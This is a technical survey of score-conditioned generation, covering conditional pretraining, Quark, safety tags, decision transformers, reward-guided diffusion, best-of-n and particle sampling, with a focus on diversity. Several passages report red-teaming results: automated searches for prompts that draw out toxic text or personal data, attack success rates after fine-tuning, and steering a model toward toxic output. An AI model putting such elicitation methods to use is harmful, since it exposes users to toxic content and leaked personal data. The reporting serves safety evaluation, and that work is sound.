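Korbak and colleagues measured diversity on the first two tasks by the entropy of individual tokens across 2,048 samples and by the share of distinct tokens within each sample, which falls when a text repeats itself. Conditional training lowered the token entropy compared with ordinary pretraining but kept repetition close to the ordinary level. Filtering showed the same pattern more weakly. The other three methods kept entropy roughly normal but slightly increased repetition. They saw no entropy collapse or serious repetition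 with any method. An appendix charts three further measures relative to ordinary pretraining: the entropy of token pairs, the share of distinct pairs, and Self-BLEU for runs of up to five tokens.

The condition itself causes some of the loss in entropy. If "good" text contains no names of people or places, it has fewer distinct words to use, and even a perfect conditional model would have a lower token entropy than an ordinary one. To measure the additional loss, one could keep only the ordinary model's samples that meet the "good" threshold and compare their entropy with that of the conditional model. Korbak and colleagues compared the conditional model with all of the ordinary model's samples, so their figures combine the two losses. The samples were also generated without a prompt, and token entropy measures word choice, so the test doesn't show whether the models would give a variety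 of ideas in reply to one question.

In a separate test, another language model searched for ten rounds for prompts that would bring out toxic text, personal details or bad code. Conditional training reduced the average toxicity of the replies by up to a factor of ten compared with ordinary pretraining. The most effective insults raised the ordinary model's toxicity to 0.96 and the conditional model's to 0.16. But toxicity was still rising after the tenth round, and the worst prompts for personal information were more effective against the conditional model (0.058) than against the ordinary one (0.036). Those prompts were lists of e-mail addresses, which the conditional model probably continued because the "good" text in its training data never contained such lists.

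### Quark's loop of sampling and retraining

A fixed dataset may contain few examples with very high scores. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) has the model write more of them. It starts with a language model, samples continuations for a set of prompts and scores each one. It then sorts the pool by score, divides it into equal quantiles and trains the model on all of them, with a token for the quantile in front of each prompt. In the next round it samples with the top quantile's token, adds the new samples to the pool and sorts it again.

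The training objective for the model p_θ is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{k}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_k}\Big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) \;-\; \beta\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid y_{<t},x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t},x,r_k)\big)\Big]$$

Here D_k is the k-th quantile, r_k is its token and p₀ is the original model. The first term is the usual language-model loss with its sign reversed. The second penalises the model for moving away from p₀ at each token. β (0.05 by default) is the weight of this penalty, not the strength of a tilt.

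Quark's KL penalty puts the original model first, whereas the penalty in the tilt's objective put the new distribution first. In principle, Quark's order gives more protection against losing options. Suppose the original model gives two words equal probability and the new one gives the first word a probability of 99%. With the original model first, the divergence is 2.33 bits, and it grows without limit as the second word's probability approaches zero. With the new model first, it is 0.92 bits and can never exceed 1 bit.

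Repeating the loop can also shift the model's outputs further than conditioning the original model once. If every round kept only the top fifth of a fresh set of samples, three rounds would leave the top 0.8% of the original distribution. Quark moves more slowly because it keeps old samples in the pool, but the threshold for the top quantile still rises during training. Lu and colleagues found that toxicity fell in every quantile from one round to the next.

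Lu and colleagues tested Quark on GPT-2 large, using prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. For each prompt they generated 25 continuations and recorded the toxicity of the worst one. The average fell from 0.527 to 0.196, while distinct-2 fell from 0.85 to 0.80 and distinct-3 from 0.85 to 0.84. On story prompts from a different collection, average worst-case toxicity fell from 0.572 to 0.193 and both distinct-n scores stayed the same. When they steered the model towards positive sentiment, the share of positive continuations of neutral prompts rose from 50% to 95%, again with a distinct-2 of 0.80.

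These losses are small, but distinct-n measures only surface variation. Their experiments that changed one part of the loop at a time are more informative. The table gives the results on validation prompts. Perplexity measures how unlikely a larger language model finds the text, so a lower value usually means more fluent writing.

| Token used for sampling | Quantiles used for training | Average worst-case toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct-2 | Distinct-3 |
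|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | All | 0.194 | 12.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Random | All | 0.286 | 12.40 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| None, original model | All | 0.291 | 12.53 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Best | Best only | 0.115 | 21.92 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| None | Best only | 0.263 | 14.19 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Training on the best quantile alone gave the lowest toxicity but cut distinct-2 from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the few texts in that quantile. But the model in the last row also trained only on the best quantile, though without any tokens, and its distinct-2 fell only to 0.73. Its toxicity also fell much less, so the larger loss of variety may come partly from how far the loop pushed the score.

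The KL penalty, by contrast, made little difference to variety. Removing it left distinct-2 at 0.79 and distinct-3 at 0.83 but raised perplexity from 12.72 to 13.29. At the strength tested, the penalty helped fluency, but the extra protection its form offers in theory did not show up in these measures.

Lu and colleagues also tried different numbers of quantiles. Using more quantiles lowered toxicity but made the text slightly less fluent. Toxicity fell because the top quantile then had a higher average score. Sampling more often during training also lowered toxicity, and it increased diversity. New samples enlarge the pool, which reduces the shortage of examples caused by using many quantiles.

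In another experiment, Lu and colleagues used a measure of variety as the score. They rewarded a smaller model for avoiding repeated word sequences and used eight quantiles. On a scale where 1 means no repetition, the model's texts improved from 0.04 to 0.35, compared with 0.61 for unlikelihood training and 0.67 for the two methods together. The training reduced repetition within a text, not similarity between texts.

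### Safety labels in recent pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used labels to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters, about fourteen times as many as Korbak and colleagues' models had. They rated web text for harm from 0 (safe) to 5. They marked only the harmful text, inserting a special tag at random positions so that the tags made up 5% of its length.

At generation time, the program uses the harm tag to filter continuations, rather than having the user request a safe label. At every step, it considers several possible continuations and checks how likely the model is to produce the tag after each one. It discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag and keeps the most probable of the remaining continuations. The model acts as its own scorer, since training on tagged text has taught it to predict where the tag belongs.

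This search method can reduce variety by itself. It keeps the most likely continuations instead of drawing them at random, so it would normally return the same text each time for the same prompt. Maini and colleagues report attack success rates, standard benchmark results and refusals of harmless requests, but they do not measure diversity in their main experiments.

They do provide evidence on filtering. After the models were fine-tuned on mathematics problems, which often weakens safety training, attacks succeeded 38.8% of the time against a model pretrained on the raw web data and 43.8% against one pretrained only on the safest text. Their explanation is that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

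Rewriting worked better than removal. The rate fell to 33.6% with added versions of the harmful text that explained its dangers, to 25.1% with examples of refusals, and to 20.0% with educational texts on why the content was harmful. The complete method, including the tags, lowered it to about 8%. When the tags were introduced only during instruction tuning, after ordinary pretraining, the rate was about 30%. This agrees with Korbak and colleagues' finding that labels work better from the start, although both studies measured this by safety and not by variety.

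### Robot policies conditioned on advantage

Robotics researchers have recently used the same method for models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Recordings of robots often contain pauses, mistakes and second attempts, so it is useful to label actions as good or bad. The score is usually the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than expected in that situation.

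Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, train a separate model to estimate how many steps remain until the robot completes its task, and calculate the advantage of each action from these estimates. They add the text "Advantage: positive" to the robot's instructions when the advantage is above a threshold set for each task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. When a human operator takes over to correct the robot, they label the operator's actions positive regardless of the estimate. They chose labels over advantage-weighted regression because weighting discards, or nearly ignores, much of the data.

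An advantage label compares an action with what was possible in the same situation, so the robot's move can be labeled positive if it was relatively good, even when things had already gone wrong. A fixed threshold on the raw score could leave such situations with almost no positive examples. Comparing each text answer with the average score for its prompt could help in the same way, because prompts on difficult subjects would also have examples with the top label.

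On the hardest tasks, such as folding varied laundry and making espresso, the full method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. These gains also reflect new practice data and human corrections, so we can't attribute them to the labels alone. Amin and colleagues measured successes per hour and the success rate, which don't measure diversity, because a robot that always folded a shirt the same way could do well on both.

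A label is useful only if the model responds to it. In *ALIGN*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that a text label may have little effect on a robot's movements because it has to pass through the language part of the model first. They compared text labels with embeddings that enter every layer of the part that generates movements. They changed only the label and measured how consistently the predicted movement changed with it. The text label had a limited effect, while the embedding had the largest effect and the highest success rate of the formats they tested. Their embedding represented a category, so they tested where the label should enter the model, but not whether a continuous score works better than bins.

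Wang and colleagues also tried to reduce errors in the labels. Earlier systems estimate a continuous score and then apply a threshold, so a small error near the threshold can turn a positive label into a negative one. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the label directly. On bowl stacking, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 82.5% for the better of two earlier methods to 87.5%. On key hanging, it rose only from 88.5% to 89.9%. With both changes, the robot stacked bowls in 27 of 30 attempts, against 17 for the best earlier system, and hung a key in 17 of 30, against 10. The key-hanging difference is hard to interpret with so few attempts.

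None of these measures assesses how much the movements vary under a single label. A robot with exactly one movement for "positive" and one for "negative" would do well on the test of whether movements change with the label.

### Conditioning compared with filtering

With unlimited data and perfect learning, a model trained only on text scoring above a threshold would learn the same distribution as a conditional model asked for text above that threshold. Any advantage in variety that conditioning has over filtering must therefore come from learning more from limited data.

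Low-scoring examples can teach the model things that are useful under a high-scoring label. An angry forum thread about beekeeping may contain insults along with facts about bees that appear nowhere else in the dataset. Filtering out the thread removes both, whereas a conditional model can learn the facts from text labelled "bad" and may be able to use them in a polite answer. Filtering also shrinks the dataset, so a developer who wants to train for the same number of tokens has to repeat the remaining text, which makes the model more likely to memorise it.

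The evidence on variety is mixed. Quark's distinct-2 fell sharply when it trained on the best quantile alone, which suggests that the other quantiles help preserve variety. But that model also had much lower toxicity (0.115 against 0.194), so part of the loss may come from a stricter condition. In Korbak and colleagues' experiments, conditional training lost more token entropy than filtering did. That comparison is also uneven, because they labelled sentences but filtered whole documents, and used a stricter threshold for the toxicity labels (0.00056) than for the filter (0.00078). A fairer test would use the same segments and threshold for both methods, match their average scores, and count the different ideas in repeated answers to the same prompts.

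The evidence on general ability favours conditioning only slightly over filtering. Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned the models from their toxicity experiment on eight language-understanding tasks. The average result was 72.1 for ordinary pretraining, 71.4 for conditional training and 71.0 for filtering. Results varied by about half a point between runs, so conditional training and filtering were practically equal. On programming problems, filtering matched ordinary pretraining when the models had a hundred attempts per problem, but conditional training did not.

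Keeping the low-scoring data, unlike filtering it out, also teaches the model to produce low-scoring text for anyone who can set the label. A company that runs the model on its own servers can fix the label and block the control tokens, but misuse is harder to prevent when others can download the model. Lu and colleagues suggest deleting the embeddings of the tokens for low scores before release, but they acknowledge that this doesn't remove the risk completely. The rest of the model still contains what it learned from the low-scoring examples, and someone with access to the weights could train a new token to bring it out.

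## Choosing the score to ask for

The user of a conditional model must choose a target score, and a bad choice can lead to poor outputs even if the model is well trained. Most datasets contain few examples near the top of their score range, so a model given a target there may copy the few it has seen. A target above that range requires the model to extrapolate.

These failures are distinct from the narrowing that the condition itself implies. Suppose every output has 16 independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the score is the first feature. Requesting a score t fixes the first feature and leaves the other fifteen as varied as before, so the true score-conditional distribution is equally broad at every t. However, the number of examples falls quickly as t rises. In a dataset of 100,000 outputs, about 2,275 score above 2, about 135 above 3 and about three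 above 4. A model that only reproduces those three has at most 1.6 bits of entropy, however many other outputs could have the same score.

The six-output example is the opposite case: even a perfect model asked for 1.0 would return F every time, and more data wouldn't help.

A developer can tell the two cases apart with the comparison suggested earlier for Korbak and colleagues' models. If the base model's samples that meet the target are more varied than the conditional model's outputs, the conditional model has failed to learn part of the distribution. The test needs many samples when the requested score is rare. In this example, a score above 4 turns up about once in 32,000 samples. If the base model never produces the requested score, the comparison is impossible, and the formula for the score-conditional distribution divides zero by zero. The conditional model's output then depends on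 how the network generalises from lower scores.

Examples run out sooner when the user requests several high scores at once. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the target as a list of numbers, one for each objective. If seven scores were independent and each had ten equally filled bins, only about one example in ten million would be in the top bin for all seven. Real scores are often positively correlated, which makes such examples more common, but conflicting scores make them rarer.

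### Copying near the top

*Modeling and Forecasting Art Movements with CGANs* (2019) describes an extreme shortage, in which every training image has a different label. A CGAN, or conditional generative adversarial network, trains a generator to produce an image for a given label and a discriminator to tell generated images from real ones. If training used only the existing labels, the generator would learn to copy the one image that goes with each label. The paper instead fits a smooth distribution to the labels and samples new ones from it, both during and after training. Its labels were lists of numbers, but a single finely measured score causes the same problem.

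Lower-scoring examples can also help. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) compared a return-conditioned agent with a network that imitated only the best 10% of the recorded data. The agent learned Atari games from 500,000 recorded steps, 1% of the full collection. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a professional gamer, it scored 267.5 on Breakout and 106.1 on Pong, while the imitator scored 28.5 and 2.5. On Qbert, imitating all the data worked slightly better than the agent. On simulated robots, where Chen and colleagues considered the data plentiful, the agent and the 10% imitator were almost equal, averaging 56.1 and 56.7. The agent seems to have learned things from the low-scoring games that it could not have learned from the few best games alone. These scores measure only skill, so we can't tell from them whether the agent's play was also more varied.

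### Requested and achieved scores

The user of a decision transformer sets a target return at the start of an episode, and the program subtracts each reward from it as the agent earns it. Chen and colleagues varied the target over a wide range and found that it was highly correlated with the agent's average return on every task. The two matched almost perfectly on Pong and on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker.

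On Seaquest, the agent could exceed the highest return in its data when asked for a higher one. This is evidence of extrapolation, but at a low level of play, since the agent scored only 2.5 in the main comparison, on a scale where a professional player scores 100.

In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) later found a much looser match between requested and achieved returns. They chose seven evenly spaced targets between the bottom 5% and the top 5% of returns in each dataset. They rescaled returns so that the lowest target was 0 and the highest was 100, then measured the average absolute difference between the two. On this scale, an agent that ignored the target and always earned 50 would have an error of 28.6. The table gives some of their results for the decision transformer and for their modified version.

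| Task | Training data | Decision transformer | Modified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Record of an agent's training | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Walker | Record of an agent's training | 8.1 | 4.0 |
| Ant | Record of an agent's training | 23.2 | 3.5 |
| HalfCheetah | One medium-skilled policy | 36.9 | 36.3 |
| Pong | 1% of game records | 20.4 | 10.4 |
| Seaquest | 1% of game records | 42.5 | 21.0 |
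| Qbert | 1% of game records | 184.1 | 40.7 |

The errors for HalfCheetah and Walker in the first two rows are small, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' plots. The error for Pong is larger than it appears in their plot, perhaps because they plotted averages. If an agent asked for 10 earns 0 in half of its episodes and 20 in the other half, its average matches the request exactly, but the typical error is 10.

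The error depends heavily on the training data. On HalfCheetah, it rose from 7.2 to 36.9 when the data came from one policy, which is higher than the error from ignoring the target. The modified version hardly reduced it. A single policy's episodes probably differ in return partly by chance, so the network learns little from them about how to get a higher or lower return.

Tanaka and colleagues attribute the poor match between requested and actual returns to attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to a transformer's next prediction. The attention weights sum to one, and in the agent they examined, most of the weight went to tokens describing the robot's state, leaving little for the return. That agent earned far more than requested at every target. Their version processes the returns separately so that they always affect the network's predictions. One added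 component draws information from the recent targets, and another uses the current target to rescale the network's internal representation of the state and action.

An agent that ignores the target return can be safer when the target is unrealistic. In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) compared the decision transformer with a simpler network that took the state and target together as one input. The simpler network's return followed the target up to about the best return in the data. For higher targets, its return fell sharply when most of the training episodes were poor, but held up when the data were better. The decision transformer stayed reliable on all three datasets they show. When they combined its state and return inputs so that it could not ignore the return, it followed the target closely but failed quickly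 for targets beyond the data.

"Reliable" here means that asking for a very high score does no harm, even if the agent doesn't achieve it. In *Generative Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Grover makes the stronger claim that related models for design can generalise to values outside their datasets, but gives no figures.

In the continuous-control tasks, Chen et al. and Nguyen et al. trained the networks to predict a single action by minimizing squared error. If the data contain two equally good actions, such a network tends to return their average. So these experiments can't show how much variety a sampling model keeps, though they are good evidence on whether the achieved score follows the requested one.

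### When a high score was luck

Asking for a high return can also select outcomes that were good by chance. For example, suppose an agent has two actions that appear equally often in the training data. The first always gives a return of 0.9, while the second gives 1 with a probability of 10% and 0 otherwise. If the user asks for a return of 1, the first action has zero probability under that condition because it never gives 1. The agent therefore always takes the second action and averages 0.1, although it could have had 0.9 every time. Asking for 0.9 would have made it choose the first action.

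In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) use a general form of this gamble and add a second one in which no target makes the agent reliably choose the better action. In the second gamble, a good action has a 90% chance of a reward of 1 but makes up only 10% of the data, while a bad action has a 10% chance of the same reward and makes up the other 90%. Both actions produce the same number of successes, so an agent asked for a reward of 1 chooses each half of the time. Its average reward is 0.5, compared with 0.9 for always choosing the good action.

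More data doesn't help, because the agent has already learned the conditional distribution correctly. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) confirmed this with a simplified version of 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. An ordinary return-conditioned agent won at most about 60% of its games, and its performance didn't improve when they increased the data from 250,000 to 5 million steps.

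Their remedy, ESPER, groups the recorded episodes so that an episode's group reveals something about the agent's actions but nothing about the environment's random events. It then replaces each episode's label with its group's average return and trains the agent on those labels. In the two-action gamble, the groups would be the two actions, with labels of 0.9 and 0.1, and a request for 0.9 would select the safe one. ESPER raised the best average result on 2048 from 0.57 to 0.81, on a scale where 1 is a certain win. By changing the target, Paster and colleagues could make the agent win anywhere from 30% to 80% of the time, but they did not measure variety under a single target.

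Paster and colleagues also prove when an agent with unlimited data will reliably achieve its goal. Learning that an episode reached the goal must not change the probabilities of the environment's random events, given the agent's actions. Brandfonbrener and colleagues instead put a limit on the shortfall. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The recorded behaviour earns the target return with a probability of at least α from every starting situation.
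- Each step has a predictable result, except with a probability of at most ε.
- The target goes down by exactly the reward received at each step.

If an episode has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average return then falls short of the target by at most

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

For ten steps and ε = 0.001, the limit is 0.4 if half of the recorded episodes earn the target. If only 1% do, the limit is 10.2, which is more than the highest possible return, so the theorem guarantees nothing even though the randomness is slight.

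Text generation often avoids this problem. When a deterministic scorer rates one finished answer, the model has written everything the score depends on. Luck affects the score again when it depends on a human reader, a user's next message or the result of a web search. Suppose every reader gives one answer 8 out of 10, while another gets 10 from one reader in ten and 2 from the rest. If each training label is a single reader's rating, a model asked for a 10 will never give the first answer but will give the second, which averages 2.8. Labelling each answer with its average rating would prevent this.

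Even when luck plays no part, the data may contain too few good examples. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a deterministic task where the agent needs about 10^(H/2) recorded episodes of H steps to learn the better first action, or ten billion episodes for 20 steps. It needs so many because return conditioning learns from the totals of whole episodes, and high totals can be extremely rare. A long text can have the same problem. If each of 20 sentences independently has an even chance of a high score, only about one text in a million will have all high-scoring sentences. If each sentence had its own label, about half the labels would be high, which is a reason to score short segments.

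### Reward and distribution shift in diffusion models

In *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023) analyse how a diffusion model's outputs change as the target reward rises. They train a reward model on a small dataset with noisy reward labels, use it to label a much larger unlabelled dataset, and train a conditional diffusion model on the result.

Their theory assumes that each output has D numbers but varies in only d independent directions, as images of faces vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count would allow. The reward is a linear function of the position within those d directions and can get worse when an output leaves them. The gap between the target a and the average true reward then has three sources: errors in the reward model, errors in the diffusion model within the d directions, and outputs that leave those directions altogether. With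 n unlabelled examples, and if the spread of the data is known, the second error is at most of order

$$a\,\max(a,d)\left(\frac{d^2D+D^2d}{n}\right)^{1/6}$$

The limit grows in proportion to a while a is below d, and in proportion to the square of a once a exceeds d. Halving the limit takes 64 times as many unlabelled examples.

A target score a can be below d and still be far above any score in the training data. In Yuan and colleagues' model, the reward has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of at most 1, so with d = 16, a target just below d would be almost 16 standard deviations above the mean, where no realistic dataset has any examples. They say that the data cover the requested outputs well enough when a is below d, but this shouldn't be used as a practical rule, because the formula describes how an upper limit grows and leaves out constant factors.

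They also ran a simulation with d = 16, D = 64 and normally distributed data, similar to the 16-feature example at the start of this section. For low targets, the average reward rose almost as much as the target did. For higher targets, it began to fall as the outputs moved away from the training data and out of the 16 directions. The true conditional distribution here is equally broad at every target, so these are errors in what the model learned. The rewards of the outputs also became more spread out and fell below the target. Anyone who measures only spread could therefore see more variety when the model is simply missing its target in more ways.

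Yuan and colleagues ran an image test with Stable Diffusion v1.5, a text-to-image model. They built an artificial reward from an image classifier with a randomly initialised final layer, and this reward turned out to favour colourful natural scenes. They trained a second network to predict the reward from noisy images, and used its predictions to steer each denoising step. For the prompt "A nice photo", they generated 100 images for each combination of five target rewards and five steering strengths. Higher targets raised the predicted reward but widened the gap between the predicted and true reward. With other prompts, such as a cat with a glass of water, higher targets made the images more colourful and eventually worse.

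In this method, a higher target also pushes harder. The steering signal is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\big(a-\mu(x)\big)\,\nabla_x\,\mu(x)$$

where μ(x) is the predicted reward and 1/σ² is the steering strength. For an image with a predicted reward of 1, a target of 16 pushes 15 times as hard as a target of 2. Some of the damage may therefore come from the force of the steering and would not necessarily occur in a model trained on score labels. Yuan and colleagues recorded rewards and judged image quality by eye, but did not measure whether the images became more alike.

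### Targets that the data support

The simplest remedy is to ask for a score at a chosen percentile of the training data, after counting how many examples reach it. In the 16-feature dataset, the top 1% would provide 1,000 examples. Both the percentile and the count should be calculated from examples with the same kind of prompt.

Nguyen and colleagues build a similar limit into training. They take episodes from about the top 5% of returns, raise the return label to at least the highest value in the dataset, and train the network to choose the same actions as before. An excessive request then produces behaviour like that of the best recorded episodes. They also show the network good episodes more often. They group the episodes into bins by return and sample bin b with a probability proportional to

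$$\frac{f_b}{f_b+\lambda}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\bar r_b-r^\ast|}{\kappa}\right)$$

where f_b is the bin's share of the data, r̄_b its average return and r* the highest return in the dataset. The second factor favours high returns, and κ controls how strongly. The first factor stops very small bins from dominating. With λ = 0.01, it is 0.91 for a bin with 10% of the data and 0.09 for one with 0.1%. The small bin still gets ten times its natural share relative to the large one, even before the second factor applies.

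This weighting and the training on raised labels improved the simpler network's performance by 18%. The decision transformer, which already handled excessive requests well, improved by 8%. In a text or image generator, repeating a few good examples would carry the same risk of memorisation as filtering.

Another remedy is to draw the target from a distribution. The multi-game agent described earlier samples a high but plausible return at every step. Chen and colleagues did the same in a small path-finding task, with a model trained only on random walks through a network of points. The model generated the highest returns it predicted were possible, chose moves to match them, and found the shortest paths. Because the model predicts which returns are possible from the current position, the target adjusts as the position changes. Drawing targets also preserves variety between scores. In the six-output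 example, drawing from the scores of 0.8 and above in proportion to their base probabilities gives the same result as the cut at 0.8.

### Pooling neighbouring scores

When scores are continuous, almost no two examples have the same one, so CcGAN, a GAN for continuous labels such as these, trains on groups of examples with similar scores. As *PcDGAN* (2021) describes the method, each training step picks a score from the data, adds a little random noise, and uses the examples whose scores are close to the result. The hard version uses the examples within a fixed window, and the soft version gives closer examples more weight.

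Pooling works best where examples are plentiful. In the 16-feature dataset, almost 8,000 examples score within 0.1 of 0, about 90 score within 0.1 of 3, and about three score within 0.1 of 4. To collect 90 examples for a target of 4, a window around that score would have to reach down to about 3.1. Most of those examples would score near the lower end, and the average of all 90 would be only 3.4. The model would learn to produce more varied outputs from them than from three examples, but many of the outputs would score too low.

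*Continuous Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks (cGAN) with Generator Regularization* (2021) points out that adding noise to the labels fills the gaps between them but makes the generator less sensitive to small changes in the requested label. It instead proposes a penalty on the generator that limits how abruptly the image can change with the label.

Later diffusion models use the same approach. *Efficient Covariance-Aware Vicinal Latent Diffusion for Continuous Conditional Image Generation* (2026) lists several, including CCDM and its successor iCCDM, as well as a version of CcGAN that adapts the neighbourhood size to the density of the data. It reports that images can still miss the requested value when few training examples have labels near it.

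*PcDGAN* applies continuous conditioning to inverse design, where an engineer specifies a numerical performance target and the model generates shapes that should meet it. Its tests found that CcGAN's outputs matched the requested values poorly when labels were unevenly distributed and sparse in places. To keep the designs diverse, PcDGAN draws on determinantal point processes, probability models that favour sets of dissimilar items by weighting each set by the determinant of its similarity matrix. For two designs with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 1 for unrelated designs, 0.36 for a similarity of 0.8 and 0 for identical designs.

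An engineer who wants alternatives needs to know how many different designs meet the target. If 90 of 100 proposals meet it but have only three basic shapes among them, the engineer has less choice than if 40 meet it with twenty shapes. Neither an average performance error nor an overall diversity score measures how many different designs succeed.

### Raising the target in steps

None of these remedies adds examples above the existing range. To go further, a developer can have the model generate new examples by asking for a score at a high percentile of those seen so far, such as the 95th. The developer then scores the new outputs and adds them to the training data. This raises the 95th percentile, so the developer asks for a slightly higher score in the next round. Quark uses a similar loop for text. The online decision transformer, which Zheng, Zhang and Grover introduced in 2022, learns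 from recorded episodes, then trains on its own and labels each with the return it actually achieved.

Each requested score in this loop stays close to the scores of the model's recent outputs, so the model never has to extrapolate far. An unusual strategy that scores very well also spreads slowly, because at first it makes up only a small part of the data. That gives people time to notice a harmful strategy and lower its score. Drawing a fixed share of every training batch, say half, from the original data also slows the model's drift away from that data.

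The loop could still reduce variety. If the three best metaphors in the original data all compare time to a river, the model will probably write more river metaphors, and the next round will have many high-scoring examples of one idea. By counting the distinct ideas among the new high-scoring outputs before raising the target each time, the developer could notice this early enough to lower the target or collect different examples.

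## Selecting outputs by score after they are generated

A developer can leave the base model unchanged, generate many outputs and select among them by score, instead of training the model to follow a score label. The model then doesn't have to learn rare labels, but every rejected output uses compute.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling draws one output at a time until one has a score in the requested range, and returns it. If a fraction q of the base model's outputs qualifies, the chance of returning a particular qualifying output y is the chance of drawing it first, plus the chance of one failure followed by y, and so on:

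$$p(y) + (1-q)\,p(y) + (1-q)^2\,p(y) + \dots = \frac{p(y)}{q}$$

Drawing outputs until one scores in the requested range samples exactly from the score-conditional distribution, so the only variety lost is what the condition itself removes. This takes 1/q draws on average, where q is the probability that a single draw scores in the range. In the six-output example, a score of at least 0.8 takes 2.5 draws on average and a score of 1.0 takes 20. The number of draws varies a lot, and 36% of requests for a score of 1.0 are still unfilled after 20 draws. A developer who stops there has to return either nothing or an output outside the range.

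The same procedure can sample from the exponential tilt. If 1 is the highest possible score, the program accepts a draw of score s with probability e^(β(s−1)). At β = 10 it accepts 11% of draws in the example, so each output takes 8.8 draws on average.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n has a fixed cost. It draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest score. Let F(t) be the probability that a base output scores at most t, and F₋(t) the probability that it scores below t. The best of n scores at most t only if all n do, so

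$$P(\text{best score}=t) = F(t)^n - F_-(t)^n$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive this formula in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* for the case where every output has a different score, so it gives the probability of a single output. If several outputs share a score and the program breaks ties at random, those outputs split the probability in proportion to their base probabilities. Best-of-n is therefore a mixture of score-conditional distributions, like the tilt. The table applies best-of-n to the six-output example.

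| n | A, B (each) | C, D (each) | E | F | Mean score | Entropy (bits) | KL from base (bits) | log n − (n−1)/n (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.635 | 2.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.225 | 0.093 | 0.098 | 0.721 | 2.50 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.065 | 0.263 | 0.158 | 0.185 | 0.814 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.207 | 0.233 | 0.337 | 0.886 | 2.07 | 1.55 | 1.74 |
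| 16 | <0.001 | 0.093 | 0.255 | 0.560 | 0.937 | 1.61 | 2.42 | 2.65 |
| 64 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.036 | 0.962 | 0.996 | 0.24 | 4.08 | 4.58 |

In this example, selection with a small n increases variety because, like a mild tilt, it moves probability from A and B to the rarer outputs. The entropy is still above the base value at n = 4, but at n = 64 nearly every request returns F. If A and B had the highest score instead, the entropy would fall from the start.

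The last column is a formula that researchers long used as the exact KL divergence. To derive it, let u be the share of base outputs that score no higher than a given draw. If no two outputs tie and each is very improbable, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw and has density nu^(n−1) for the best of n. The divergence is the average of log(nu^(n−1)) under that density. Since log u then averages −1/n, the result is

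$$\log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is an upper bound. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence can never exceed 1 bit, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. They also showed that the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ if no output has a base probability above δ. For n = 16 and δ of one in a million, this bound is about 0.0005, so the formula is accurate for long texts, where any exact wording is very unlikely.

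Best-of-n with n = 8 has nearly the same mean score and entropy as the tilt with β = 10. But best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, and it can make no output more than n times as likely as before. The one-in-a-million output with a mistaken score of 2.0 made up 16% of the tilt's samples. With best-of-n at n = 64, it would make up at most 64 in a million.

Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring of n draws, so no other rule for choosing among the same draws gets a higher measured score. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses this fact to compare best-of-n with approximate rejection sampling. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) nevertheless finds best-of-n suboptimal in general. Taking the maximum also tends to select outputs that the scorer has mistakenly rated too high.

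### Scoring outputs before they are finished

Rejection sampling and best-of-n both complete outputs that they then throw away. Particle methods, also known as sequential Monte Carlo, score outputs while they are still unfinished. The program generates N partial outputs, called particles, in parallel. At certain points it scores them and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. It then draws N new particles from the current ones in proportion to their weights, a step called resampling, which copies promising particles and drops weak ones. The copies continue independently.

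*A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) applies this to image and text diffusion models, with the exponential tilt as the target. One way to reach the tilt is to weight each particle by e^(β × the rise in its predicted score since the last check), because the rises add up to the final score. The result approaches the tilt as the number of particles grows, but it is approximate with four or eight.

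The saving is largest when the desired score is rare. As a safety test, Singhal and colleagues steered a text diffusion model towards toxic text. The base model produced toxic text 0.3% of the time, compared with 3.7% for best-of-8 and 53.4% for steering with eight particles. Distinct-2, a measure of diversity, fell only from 0.91 to 0.89.

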